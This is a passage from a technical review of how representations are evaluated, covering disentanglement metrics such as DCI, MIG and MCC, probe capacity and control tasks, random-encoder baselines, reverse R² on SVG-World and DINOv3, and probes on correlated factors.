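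Eastwood and colleagues confirmed this on the photographs in MPI3D, using small neural networks as the larger probes. A linear mixture of the true labels had an explicitness (E) of 1.0 but a disentanglement score of only 0.13. A β-VAE's code was much more disentangled than an ordinary VAE's (0.46 against 0.15), but their explicitness was nearly the same (0.74 and 0.71).

E has to be read together with informativeness, because a code of pure noise has an E of 1. No probe beats the baseline on such a code, so the curve is flat and the area is zero. E also depends on the type of probe. The mixed labels had an E of 0.72 with random forests, whose trees split on one coordinate at a time and need many splits to approximate a diagonal boundary. The scale for capacity also has to be chosen, but switching between a linear and a logarithmic scale barely changed the ranking of the codes.

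The size score is the number of factors divided by the number of coordinates. Eastwood and colleagues report it because larger codes tend to get higher explicitness scores. In autoencoders trained on MPI3D, explicitness (E) rose from 0.71 with seven coordinates to 0.93 with 500.

To test whether E is useful, they evaluated 30 codes on 14 further tasks. Across the codes, E correlated at 0.96 with the average performance of linear probes, while the disentanglement and completeness scores correlated much more weakly. This supports E as a measure of how easily a linear model can use a code. However, the tasks favour E because they involved predicting weighted sums of the factors or whether a factor was above its median, which a linear probe can do from any code that represents the factors linearly.

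### How far the metrics agree on trained models

The metrics might still agree on codes from real models, which may be less awkward than constructed ones. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* reports the largest test of this. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models with six VAE methods on eight image datasets. They computed seven metrics for each model and compared the resulting rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

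The metrics correlated strongly on dSprites and two of its variants, one with coloured shapes and one with backgrounds from *The Scream*, but only mildly on the other datasets. The main exception was the modularity score, which did not correlate consistently with the rest. A score for robustness to changes in other factors was a partial exception. The most strongly correlated pairs were the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, and MIG and DCI disentanglement.

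Even MIG and DCI disentanglement can rank individual models differently. Locatello and colleagues describe two models trained on 3D Shapes whose latent traversals look about equally disentangled. One had twice the other's MIG (0.66 against 0.33) but a lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 against 0.94).

Disagreements between the metrics can arise at either of two stages. The first stage estimates a table of how strongly each coordinate relates to each factor, and the second condenses the table into a score. In experiments, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness always agreed closely when they used the same table, as expected of three measures of compactness. They agreed less with DCI disentanglement. Estimating the table differently, for example with mutual information instead of decision trees, also changed the ranking of the models.

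The disagreement matters for choosing a model. Locatello and colleagues picked the training settings with the best score in one set of runs, then compared a new run at those settings with a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset, the new run was at least as good 81.9% of the time by the same metric and 62.1% of the time by a different metric. About 50% would mean that the selection had not helped. An earlier version of the study with seven datasets, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), reported 62.6% for a different metric on the same dataset.

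Locatello and colleagues also compared the metrics with probe accuracy, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees to predict the factors from each code. On the dSprites variants, every metric except the modularity score correlated with accuracy. The correlation was weaker on 3D Shapes and weak or absent on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars. The dSprites results therefore don't show that probe accuracy can substitute for a disentanglement metric on other datasets. Even on dSprites, the researchers could not tell whether disentanglement helps prediction or whether the metrics partly measure how much information a code holds.

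### Codes with known properties

Carbonneau and colleagues saw similar disagreement between metrics in 36 versions of a β-VAE, with different values of β and different numbers of coordinates. On both Cars3D and small NORB, the rankings from different metrics often correlated weakly or even negatively. Nobody knows the correct ranking of trained models, so Carbonneau and colleagues defined codes directly as functions of the factors to vary one property at a time.

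One test started with a perfect code for eight factors and gradually replaced it with noise. Most metrics fell to nearly zero, but DCI with a lasso predictor gave pure noise more than 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. The lasso sets many weights to zero, and the few that remain by chance look like a code with one coordinate per factor. A good disentanglement score therefore means little unless the predictors are accurate.

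Another test gradually blended each factor with a neighbour, so that every coordinate depended on two factors. The explicitness scores stayed high, as they should for a linear mixture. The β-VAE score stayed perfect even when the two factors had equal weight, for the same reason as in Sepliarskaia and colleagues' three-factor example. Some other scores fell to zero at equal weight, the same value they would give if every coordinate mixed all the factors. DCI disentanglement can distinguish these cases. With eight factors, a coordinate that matters equally for two of them scores 1 − log₈ 2, or 0.67.

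A third test used codes in which each factor, an angle θ, had several coordinates to itself. These codes are modular but not compact.

| Coordinates for each angle | DCI disentanglement, random forest | DCI completeness, random forest | DCI completeness, lasso | MIG | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin θ, cos θ | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| θ, θ | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| θ, θ, θ, θ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

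Only the random forest version of completeness distinguished two copies from four. MIG and SAP compare just the top two coordinates, so a second copy already reduces both to zero. The lasso uses one copy and ignores the others, so a redundant code looks compact. SAP also overrates the sine and cosine code. The sine accounts for the code's whole linear R² of 0.61 and the cosine adds nothing, so the angle appears to have one main coordinate.

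Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with random forests as the best all-round metric, although it was by far the slowest and needs careful tuning to avoid overfitting. They do not consider the modularity score a reliable measure of modularity, partly because dividing by the largest mutual information inflates the score when all the values are small.

### A β-VAE score of 0.945 and a DCI of 0.009

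Tonnaer and colleagues, who measured disentanglement through transformations, found a particularly large disagreement between two metrics. In their Square dataset, a square can move horizontally and vertically, and it reappears on the opposite side when it leaves the image. On this dataset, an ordinary VAE scored 0.945 on the β-VAE metric but only 0.009 on DCI disentanglement.

Both positions are cyclic, so each needs at least two coordinates. This lowers completeness but does not by itself explain the low disentanglement score, because the code (sin θ, cos θ) also uses two coordinates per factor and scored 1.0 for disentanglement with a random forest. The VAE's score can be near zero only if most of the coordinates that matter are about equally important for both positions.

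Cyclic factors probably make such mixing more likely. Eastwood and Williams expected a model with a standard normal prior to spread a cyclic factor non-linearly over several coordinates. With two cyclic factors, more coordinates can respond to both. The β-VAE score can stay high despite this mixing. It does so for the white square after a 40° rotation, although neither of that square's factors is cyclic.

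### Four requirements that no metric fully meets

Joshi and colleagues also constructed their codes by hand, typically with five factors and 1,000 examples. They tested the metrics against four requirements:

1. Correlations between the factors should not change the score.
2. A code should score 1 if it keeps every factor that can vary independently, and less than 1 if it loses any of them.
3. Additional coordinates should not change the score if the code recovers the factors equally well without them.
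4. A code unrelated to the factors should score about 0.

They concentrated on MCC, DCI disentanglement and R², and ran further tests on other metrics. The table gives their verdicts.

| Metric | Unaffected by correlation | Detects lost factors | Unaffected by extra coordinates | Near 0 for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | No | No | No | No |
| MIG | No | No | No | Partly |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
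| R² | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |

**Correlated factors.** Suppose a code for two factors has the coordinates z₁ + εz₂ and εz₁ + z₂, with ε between 0 and 1, and the factors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ. Joshi and colleagues show that each matched correlation, and so the MCC of this code, is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

For ε = 0.5, the MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation ρ is 0.9. The mixing is the same in both cases, but the correlated factors are so similar that a mixture of them resembles either one. For this mixture, the MCC approaches 1 as ρ does, but in the white square's 45° rotation, the coordinate y − x shrinks towards zero as x and y become more alike, and the MCC falls towards 0.5.

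DCI disentanglement separated mixed codes from clean ones better, but it was close to zero for almost any mixing, so it was hard to tell a mixed code from a useless one. R² stayed at 1 because the affine map from the code back to the factors does not depend on how the factors are correlated.

MCC can be far too high when a code has fewer coordinates than there are factors, because it scores only the matched pairs. A code that keeps only one of ten factors still gets 1.0. Its average R² across all ten factors is 0.1, the share of factors it keeps.

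Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI's disentanglement score approaches 1 however many factors are missing, because a factor that no coordinate can predict receives no importance. But in their experiment, the score declined steadily as they removed factors. Normalisation may explain the difference. Some versions of DCI scale the importances for each factor to add up to 1, so a predictor's meaningless importances for a lost factor count as much as the real ones.

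A code can omit a factor without losing information. In an electric circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so a code that contains current and resistance does not need a third coordinate for voltage. None of the metrics detected this kind of redundancy, in which one factor depends on two others, though R² and DCI detected the simpler case where one factor was the cube of another.

Joshi and colleagues increased the number of coordinates from one to ten per factor. All the metrics remained stable only when the extra coordinates were rescaled copies of single factors. When every coordinate was a linear mixture of several factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the code was no less mixed. This is probably because, among 50 mixtures of five factors, a few will by chance consist mostly of one factor, and the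 predictor can rely on those.

MCC had the opposite problem and scored some modular codes too low. When each factor had its own group of coordinates but no single coordinate was enough to recover it, as with sines and cosines, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to 0.65 with ten. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1.

R² failed on a code that contained a non-linear copy of each factor plus coordinates that combined several factors non-linearly, such as z₁z₂. Each factor could be recovered exactly from a single coordinate, but R² collapsed as the number of coordinates grew. The cause is not entirely clear, because Joshi and colleagues describe their R² as linear in one place and non-linear in another. A linear probe would be unable to invert the non-linear copies, and the extra coordinates would give it more ways to overfit.

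MCC was 0.83 for a code of random numbers with half as many coordinates as examples and as many factors as coordinates. In a small sample, correlations differ from zero by chance, and MCC uses the largest ones. It also uses the same examples to choose the pairing and to score it. R² stayed near zero because it was computed on held-out examples, where chance patterns in the training data don't improve predictions.

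Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever the number of coordinates m exceeds a tenth of the number of examples n. This rule is too simple, because they estimate the score of a random code as roughly √(2 ln m / n), which depends on more than the ratio of m to n. The estimates they list beside the 0.83 and similar results match codes with only ten coordinates, and therefore 20 examples. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 examples, the ratio is the same, but the formula gives only about 0.05. Their other recommendation, to compute every metric on a random code of the same size, is safer because it does not depend on a formula.

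### What linear R² adds

Linear R² does better in these tests than its insensitivity to rotation might suggest. It does not reward noise, and it falls when a code loses an independent factor. But if the lost factor correlates with one that the code keeps, the probe can partly predict it, and Joshi and colleagues found that R² then exceeded the share of factors retained.

R² is most informative alongside a metric that scores individual coordinates. If a code has one coordinate per factor, an R² of 1 with an MCC of 0.71 means the code contains every factor but mixes them linearly. An MCC of 1 with an R² of 0.1 means the code has separated a tenth of the factors and lost the rest. If R² is low but all DCI scores are perfect with a flexible predictor, each factor probably has its own coordinate on a non-linear scale.

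## High-dimensional codes and random encoders

A linear probe gets a held-out R² near zero on a code of random numbers because the code has no connection to the images. The output of a random encoder, a network with untrained weights, still depends on the image. If that output has enough coordinates, a linear probe can use it to predict the factors well, even on new images. High dimension also helps a probe memorise its training labels, but memorisation does not help it predict the factors of new images.

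### Memorising the training labels

A linear probe on a code c with d coordinates computes w·c + b, so it has d + 1 adjustable numbers. If it is trained on d + 1 codes, each with a label y of 1 or −1, the equations w·c + b = y have as many unknowns as equations. They have a solution for every choice of labels if the codes are in general position, meaning no hyperplane contains more than d of them. With 768 coordinates, a probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on 769 randomly labelled images.

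For larger sets, Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that a hyperplane can produce. For N codes in general position, the number is

2 [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Three points in the plane allow all 8 labellings, and four points allow 14 of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings are those that pair opposite corners.

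*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds one code at a time. If a hyperplane that produces the current labelling can pass through the new code, tilting it slightly one way or the other gives the new code either label. If none can, the new code can take only one label.

For d = 768, a hyperplane can produce 84% of all possible labellings of 1,500 codes, 50% of those of 1,538 codes, 6% of those of 1,600 and less than 0.01% of those of 1,700. The share is always 50% when there are two codes per adjustable weight, and Cover proposed this ratio as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

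Several hyperplanes may fit the training labels equally well but classify a new code differently. Cover called such a code ambiguous. His counts, averaged over all separable labellings, imply that when d is large, almost every new code is ambiguous if there are fewer than 2d training codes, and one in nine is still ambiguous with 10d. In practice, categories tend to cluster, and training tends to put the hyperplane midway between them. Cover's counts leave out both tendencies, which help the probe classify new codes. Neither helps when labels are assigned by coin toss, so held-out accuracy then stays around 50% however well the probe fits its training set.

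A linear probe may also be able to memorise fewer labels on real codes than the codes' length suggests. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that data on a low-dimensional set are usually not in general position, and extend Cover's capacity to such sets. If all the codes lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, a hyperplane through the origin has a capacity of 20 codes, even if each code has 768 coordinates. A curved set can have a larger capacity than a flat one of the same dimension because it spreads across more directions.

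### Control tasks and selectivity

Held-out testing catches memorisation only if the test examples are new, and in text they often aren't, because the same words appear in both training and test sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that predict a word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model whose code for a word depends on the surrounding sentence. Such a probe could do well by identifying each word and outputting its usual tag, memorised from the training data.

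Their control task measures how well a probe can do this. It assigns each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and uses that tag every time the word occurs. The assignment has no linguistic meaning, so a probe has to learn it word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
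|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scores 0.1 percentage points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the random one, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises a lot. Hewitt and Liang could severely restrict both types of probe with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, then the usual way to restrict a probe, did not reliably help.

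Control tasks therefore address memorisation, especially the kind an ordinary split misses because the same items appear in both the training and test sets. Each image in dSprites occurs only once, so a probe trained on random labels for some images could not predict the labels of others, and the usual held-out test is sufficient. A closer parallel to words would be a set of photographs with several pictures of each person and one random label per person.

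Critics have disputed how to interpret the control score. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task only memorises, which makes the task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on a control task and appeared to be the least selective method, but other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which should require less tuning of the probe.

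*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to a shortcut other than word identity. Its probes predict which hidden states from a language model's chain of thought lead to success when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform this control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

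*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes further and takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Hewitt and Liang's own baseline is a reason for caution. For it, they ran ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained network and fitted a linear probe to the output.

| Code | Part of speech, linear probe | Selectivity |
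|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

The untrained network's accuracy is within one percentage point of both ELMo layers', and its selectivity of 20.6 would look respectable by itself. Its trained word vectors account for part of this success. Selectivity favours ELMo's second layer more clearly than accuracy does, and Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on this layer rely less on word identity. But a random assignment of tags to words is deliberately irregular, so poor performance on it is weak evidence about whether a random encoder makes regular properties easy to decode.

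### Why random features can decode a factor

Suppose an input is a single number u, and each random feature is a ramp that stays at zero up to a random threshold and then rises in a straight line. A weighted sum of a few ramps is a crude zigzag, but a weighted sum of hundreds can closely follow almost any smooth curve, even though the thresholds are random. A linear probe can therefore fit such a curve by learning only the weights.

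Rahimi and Recht (2007) put this to practical use in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Kernel machines make predictions from these similarities, which is slow on large datasets. Rahimi and Recht replaced each input with random features whose inner products approximate the kernel, then trained fast linear models on them. On large classification and regression tasks, the linear models beat the best kernel machines of the time.

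Kutluozen and colleagues apply the theory to probes. Let ψ(x) stand for one randomly drawn feature of an image x. If a factor z is smooth enough for the kernel in question, it equals an average over all possible random features,

z(x) = E[β ψ(x)],

where the weight β depends on which feature is drawn. An encoder with d random features provides a sample from this population, and a probe can use the sample average in place of the full one. For k factors, the expected squared error, summed over the factors, is at most

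kK²R² / d,

where K is the largest value that a feature can take and R limits the root-mean-square size of the weights. Irregular factors need a larger R. If K = 1 and R = 3, the error for the two positions of the white square is at most 18/d, or 0.023 for d = 768. Since x and y each have a variance of 1/3, that corresponds to an average R² of at least 0.96.

This error is an average over all images, so testing on new ones does not remove the effect. But the bound does not cover how many examples the probe needs to find good weights. R can also be enormous for a factor that depends on the pixels in a complicated way, so whether 768 features are enough has to be measured.

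A linear probe can recover some factors without an encoder. The white square always contains the same number of white pixels, so its horizontal position is the sum of those pixels' horizontal positions divided by that number. This is a linear function of the image. A probe on the 4,096 raw pixels therefore gets an R² of 1 for x and y, apart from rounding to whole pixels.

### Linear world models and reverse R²

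Kutluozen and colleagues define a stricter property than linear decodability. An encoder f is a linear world model of the factors z if

f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + ε(x),

where z̃ contains the factors after rescaling them to unit variance and removing their correlations, μ is a constant, and the residual ε is uncorrelated with the factors and has little variance compared with Wz̃. In other words, most of the variation in the code has to be an affine function of the factors. Linear decodability only requires that the factors be somewhere in the code.

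An ordinary probe predicts z from the code, and its score is here the forward R². A reverse probe is a linear regression that predicts the whole code from z. Its score is

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − Vz(x) − m‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²,

with V and m chosen to make the error as small as possible. This is the share of the code's total variance that is linear in the factors. For the white square's raw pixels, the forward R² is 1, but if the square is a tenth as wide as the image, the reverse R² is only about 0.02. Each pixel is black most of the time and white in a small region, a pattern that no linear function of x and y can reproduce.

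The reverse measure comes from neuroscience, where researchers had usually tested only how well artificial networks predict neurons. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) tested how well neurons in a macaque's inferotemporal cortex predict the networks' units. Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Mappings between two monkeys showed no such asymmetry. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, along with a toolkit for testing other models.

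A low reverse R² may simply mean that the code varies in many more directions than there are factors. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore compute a ceiling. If the factors have r independent directions, any linear image of them lies in at most r dimensions, and no r-dimensional subspace contains more variance than the code's top r principal components. With λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … as the variances along the principal components, reverse R² cannot exceed

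C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … ).

Dividing reverse R² by C gives the fraction of the attainable share that the factors take up.

They add two further tests. Spectral concentration rescales each of the top r principal components to unit variance, then averages the fraction of each component's variance that a linear function of the factors explains. It therefore measures whether the leading directions follow the factors, regardless of how much variance those directions carry. The transfer test trains a probe on images in one visual style and applies it to another, which is somewhat like testing a probe on held-out combinations of factor values. A linear world model should do well on all three tests, so a poor result on any of them is evidence that the encoder is not one, though good results do not prove that it is.

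### Three networks with the same forward R²

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests in a simulation with two factors, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They turned each pair of values into 256 random cosine waves and fed those into a small network, whose width they varied from 4 to 1,024. They left some networks with random weights and trained others to predict the two factors through a linear output layer, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

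With random weights, forward R² rose with width and was close to 1 at a width of about 100, while reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. The table shows the results at the largest width. The last column gives the results for a probe trained on points less than 0.8 from the centre and tested on points outside that circle.

| Network, width 1,024 | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Forward R² outside the training region |
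|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

The two trained networks solve the same task equally well but organise their codes differently. Kutluozen and colleagues' explanation is that an output layer needs large weights to read a factor from a direction in which the code barely varies. Weight decay penalises large weights, which pushes the factors into the directions of greatest variance.

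The random network's reverse R² comes from its input. The cosine waves had a reverse R² of 0.25 before the network processed them, and the random layers roughly preserved it. The random network's score is about 0.8 of its low ceiling, compared with 0.98 for the network trained without weight decay, so dividing by the ceiling removes most of the gap between them. Spectral concentration separated random from trained networks well at small widths but less well at a width of 1,024, where the random network reached 0.71. In this simulation, the raw reverse R² distinguishes the networks best.

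### Trained encoders on SVG-World

SVG-World is a set of drawn scenes for testing real encoders, each with four people and two animals. The same 10,000 layouts are drawn in two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld. The probes predict the horizontal position and depth of each of the six figures, twelve values in all. The main encoder, DINOv3-B/16, was trained on unlabeled photographs and encodes each image as 768 coordinates.

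DINOv3's forward R² was 0.88, which many researchers would accept as evidence that it represents position linearly. Its reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. On AquaWorld, DINOv3 reached 0.35 of its ceiling and the random version reached 0.05. The positions therefore account for far more of the variance in the trained code than in the random one, but still only a small part of it. The variance that the positions predict is more concentrated in the trained code, where 17 principal components hold 90% of it, than in the random encoders, which need 55 to 59.

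The next table averages results over the two styles and uses a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation. Each cell gives the trained encoder's result first and the random encoder's second. CLIP learned to match images with captions. This ResNet-50 is an image classifier, like the one Alain and Bengio probed.

| Encoder | Coordinates | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Fraction of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
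|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 384 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 768 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 1,024 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 768 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 |

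Within the DINOv3 family, a probe decodes the positions slightly better from larger models, but the positions account for a smaller share of those models' variance. Choosing an encoder by probe accuracy would therefore select the one whose code is least dominated by the factors. The random versions also improve with size, from 0.45 to 0.74, as the theory of random features predicts. Something besides width also matters, since the random CLIP and DINOv3-B/16 encoders both have 768 coordinates but differ by 0.21.

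The results also held for photographs. On the 40 CelebA attributes, trained DINOv3 and CLIP encoders reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceilings, while random encoders reached 0.07 to 0.11.

### Transfer between visual styles

Kutluozen and colleagues tested transfer by training a probe on DINOv3's codes for one style and applying it to the other, after subtracting each style's mean from its codes. They used the average over image patches as the code and measured the correlation between predicted and true positions.

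| Encoder | Same style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, trained | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| DINOv3, random | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Both encoders lost about the same amount, so the trained one kept its lead of roughly 0.4. The team considers this the strongest sign that DINOv3 has learned something about position that does not depend on style. The animals' positions transferred best, with a correlation of about 0.76, while the random encoder's predictions for them were close to useless.

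Correlation ignores errors of scale, so it can be high even when a probe's predictions are far off. Without adjustment, the transferred probe's R² was as low as −58.8. After the team rescaled the probe's output using half of the images in the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for random encoders. DINOv3's position directions are therefore only partly shared between the styles, and a probe trained on one style cannot be reused unchanged on the other. Training the encoder does not always improve transfer. CLIP's random version transferred almost as well as the trained one (0.31 against 0.34), and the random ResNet-50 did better than the trained one (0.46 against 0.27).

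### How strong the case against forward R² is

In theory, forward R² becomes uninformative with enough random features, but 768 were not enough on SVG-World. The trained DINOv3 encoder scored 0.91 and the random one 0.66, a difference Kutluozen and colleagues attribute to pretraining. The trained encoder's advantage was greatest for small objects. In an earlier set of drawn faces, the random encoder predicted a face's position, size and skin colour about as well as the trained one, with an R² above 0.85. For eye colour and the geometry of the eyes and mouth, it reached at most 0.23, while the trained encoder scored between 0.67 and 0.99. A high forward R² for a small detail is therefore better evidence of learning than the same score for a large object's position.

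That defence of the probe depends on including the random encoder, and the result varies between datasets and architectures. The random ResNet-50 beat the trained one on SVG-World, and on 3D Shapes DINOv3 tied with its random version at 0.96. A linear probe on the raw pixels of 32-by-32 colour versions of the SVG-World images reached 0.995, higher than every encoder in the table, although on dSprites it reached only 0.50. An R² of 0.9 for position on SVG-World therefore doesn't show that an encoder has made position easier to decode than it was in the image.

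In the reverse test on SVG-World, the pixels had an R² of 0.17, nearly the same as DINOv3's, and reached 0.42 of their ceiling, a larger fraction than DINOv3 reached. Training raised the share of variance explained by the factors well above its level in a random transformer, but not clearly above its level in the input pixels.

On the standard disentanglement datasets, the random version of DINOv3 actually had the higher reverse R².

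| Dataset | Forward R², trained / random | Reverse R², trained / random | Fraction of ceiling, trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D (realistic renderings) | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

Kutluozen and colleagues trace this to the simplicity of the images. When one object appears against a plain background, its position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84. The random encoders' outputs stay close to the input and vary mainly in a few directions, so their reverse R² is also high, even though they have learned nothing. After dividing by the ceiling, the trained encoder scores higher than the random ones on MPI3D but not on the other two datasets.

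Which encoder scores higher can depend on how the factors are encoded as numbers. When each hue in 3D Shapes was written as a sine and a cosine, the trained DINOv3 encoder's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the random encoder's. When every factor was a single number on an even scale, the trained encoder's was 0.08 higher. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore warn against treating reverse R² as a general measure of encoder quality. They recommend reporting it with its ceiling, probe accuracy, the spectral results and a transfer test.

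None of these quantities measures modularity. For the white square, the code (x, y) has a reverse R² of 1, and so does every invertible affine mixture of it, because a linear function of x and y reproduces each mixture exactly. A well-separated code can also score badly. Suppose a code has 768 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and twelve of them each store one position. Its reverse R² is only 12/768, or 0.016, but that is also the ceiling, so the fraction of the ceiling is 1. If the variance of the other 756 coordinates doubles, that fraction falls to one half and spectral concentration falls to zero, although each position still has its own coordinate.

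## Correlated factors and combinations the probe has not seen

Suppose two attributes, A and B, are each present in half of a set of images, and they agree (both present or both absent) in 90% of them. A code stores B but not A. The best probe for A answers "present" whenever B is present, and it scores 90% on held-out images from the same set. On images where A and B are independent, the same probe scores 50%, no better than guessing.

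An ordinary held-out split cannot reveal the problem, because a random division leaves A and B agreeing in about 90% of both the training and the test images. A larger test set only makes the estimate of that 90% more precise, and cross-validation repeats the same comparison. A control with random labels would not detect the problem either, because the probe is not memorising anything.

Splitting the score by combination reveals when a probe for A is reading a code for B instead. Such a probe is right about every image in which A and B agree and wrong about every image in which they differ. The check needs enough images in which they differ, because if A and B always agreed, no test on those images could distinguish a code for A from a code for B.

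### Correlation in the encoder's data and in the probe's data

The code in this example has lost A, perhaps because A and B were also correlated when the encoder was trained. But a probe can fail in the same way on a code that represents both attributes separately. Let each attribute have its own coordinate, with 1 for present and −1 for absent. B's coordinate c₂ is exact, while A's coordinate c₁ has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the probe's training data have the 90% agreement, the log-odds that A is present are

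2c₁ + (ln 9)c₂ ≈ 2c₁ + 2.2c₂,

so the best linear probe for A gives more weight to B's coordinate than to A's.

| Probe for A | Accuracy, A and B agree in 90% | Accuracy, A and B independent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correlated data | 93% | 72% |
| Trained on independent data | 84% | 84% |

This code is modular, and retraining the probe on data with independent factors fixes the problem. Retraining cannot fix the code that stores only B, but it does reveal the lost information, since accuracy falls to 50%. Probe data with independent factors are therefore better for finding out what a code contains, whatever data the encoder learned from. If a dataset such as CelebA does not supply them, an experimenter can discard images until all four combinations are equally common, but this leaves only 200 of 1,000 images when the factors agree in 90% of them.

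### What encoders learn from correlated factors

Training a VAE encourages it to mix correlated factors because it pushes the coordinates of the code towards independence. If each coordinate depended on only one factor, independent coordinates would imply independent factors, but the factors in the data are correlated. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) use this argument in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* to prove that a model with independent latent variables can match the distribution of such data perfectly only if its code is entangled. A disentangled model would also generate combinations of factors that the data lack, much as in the argument about StyleGAN's input space.

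If two normally distributed factors z₁ and z₂ have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, their sum z₁ + z₂ and difference z₁ − z₂ can serve as the independent coordinates of a code. A linear probe on this code recovers both factors exactly, even though each coordinate mixes them. But the difference carries only 5% of the total variance, so a model with limited capacity may drop it. A probe on the sum alone has an R² of 0.95 for each factor on the correlated data, which falls to 0.5 when the same probe is tested on independent data.

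Träuble and colleagues tested how real models behave by correlating one pair of factors at a time. They drew the pair with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where c₁ and c₂ are the two factor values and α matches their ranges. A smaller σ, measured as a fraction of the range, means a stronger correlation. All other factors stayed independent. The team made five such datasets from 3D Shapes, dSprites and MPI3D, and for each dataset and strength they trained 180 models: six VAE methods with six settings and five random starting points.

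When the correlation was strong, two coordinates typically each encoded both factors. One followed the direction in which the factors rise together, and the other followed the narrow direction across it, like the sum and difference above. Träuble and colleagues measured this with a pairwise entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to separate in the code. The table gives the average score for the correlated pair and, after the slash, the median for the other pairs.

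| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the robot arm's two angles | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

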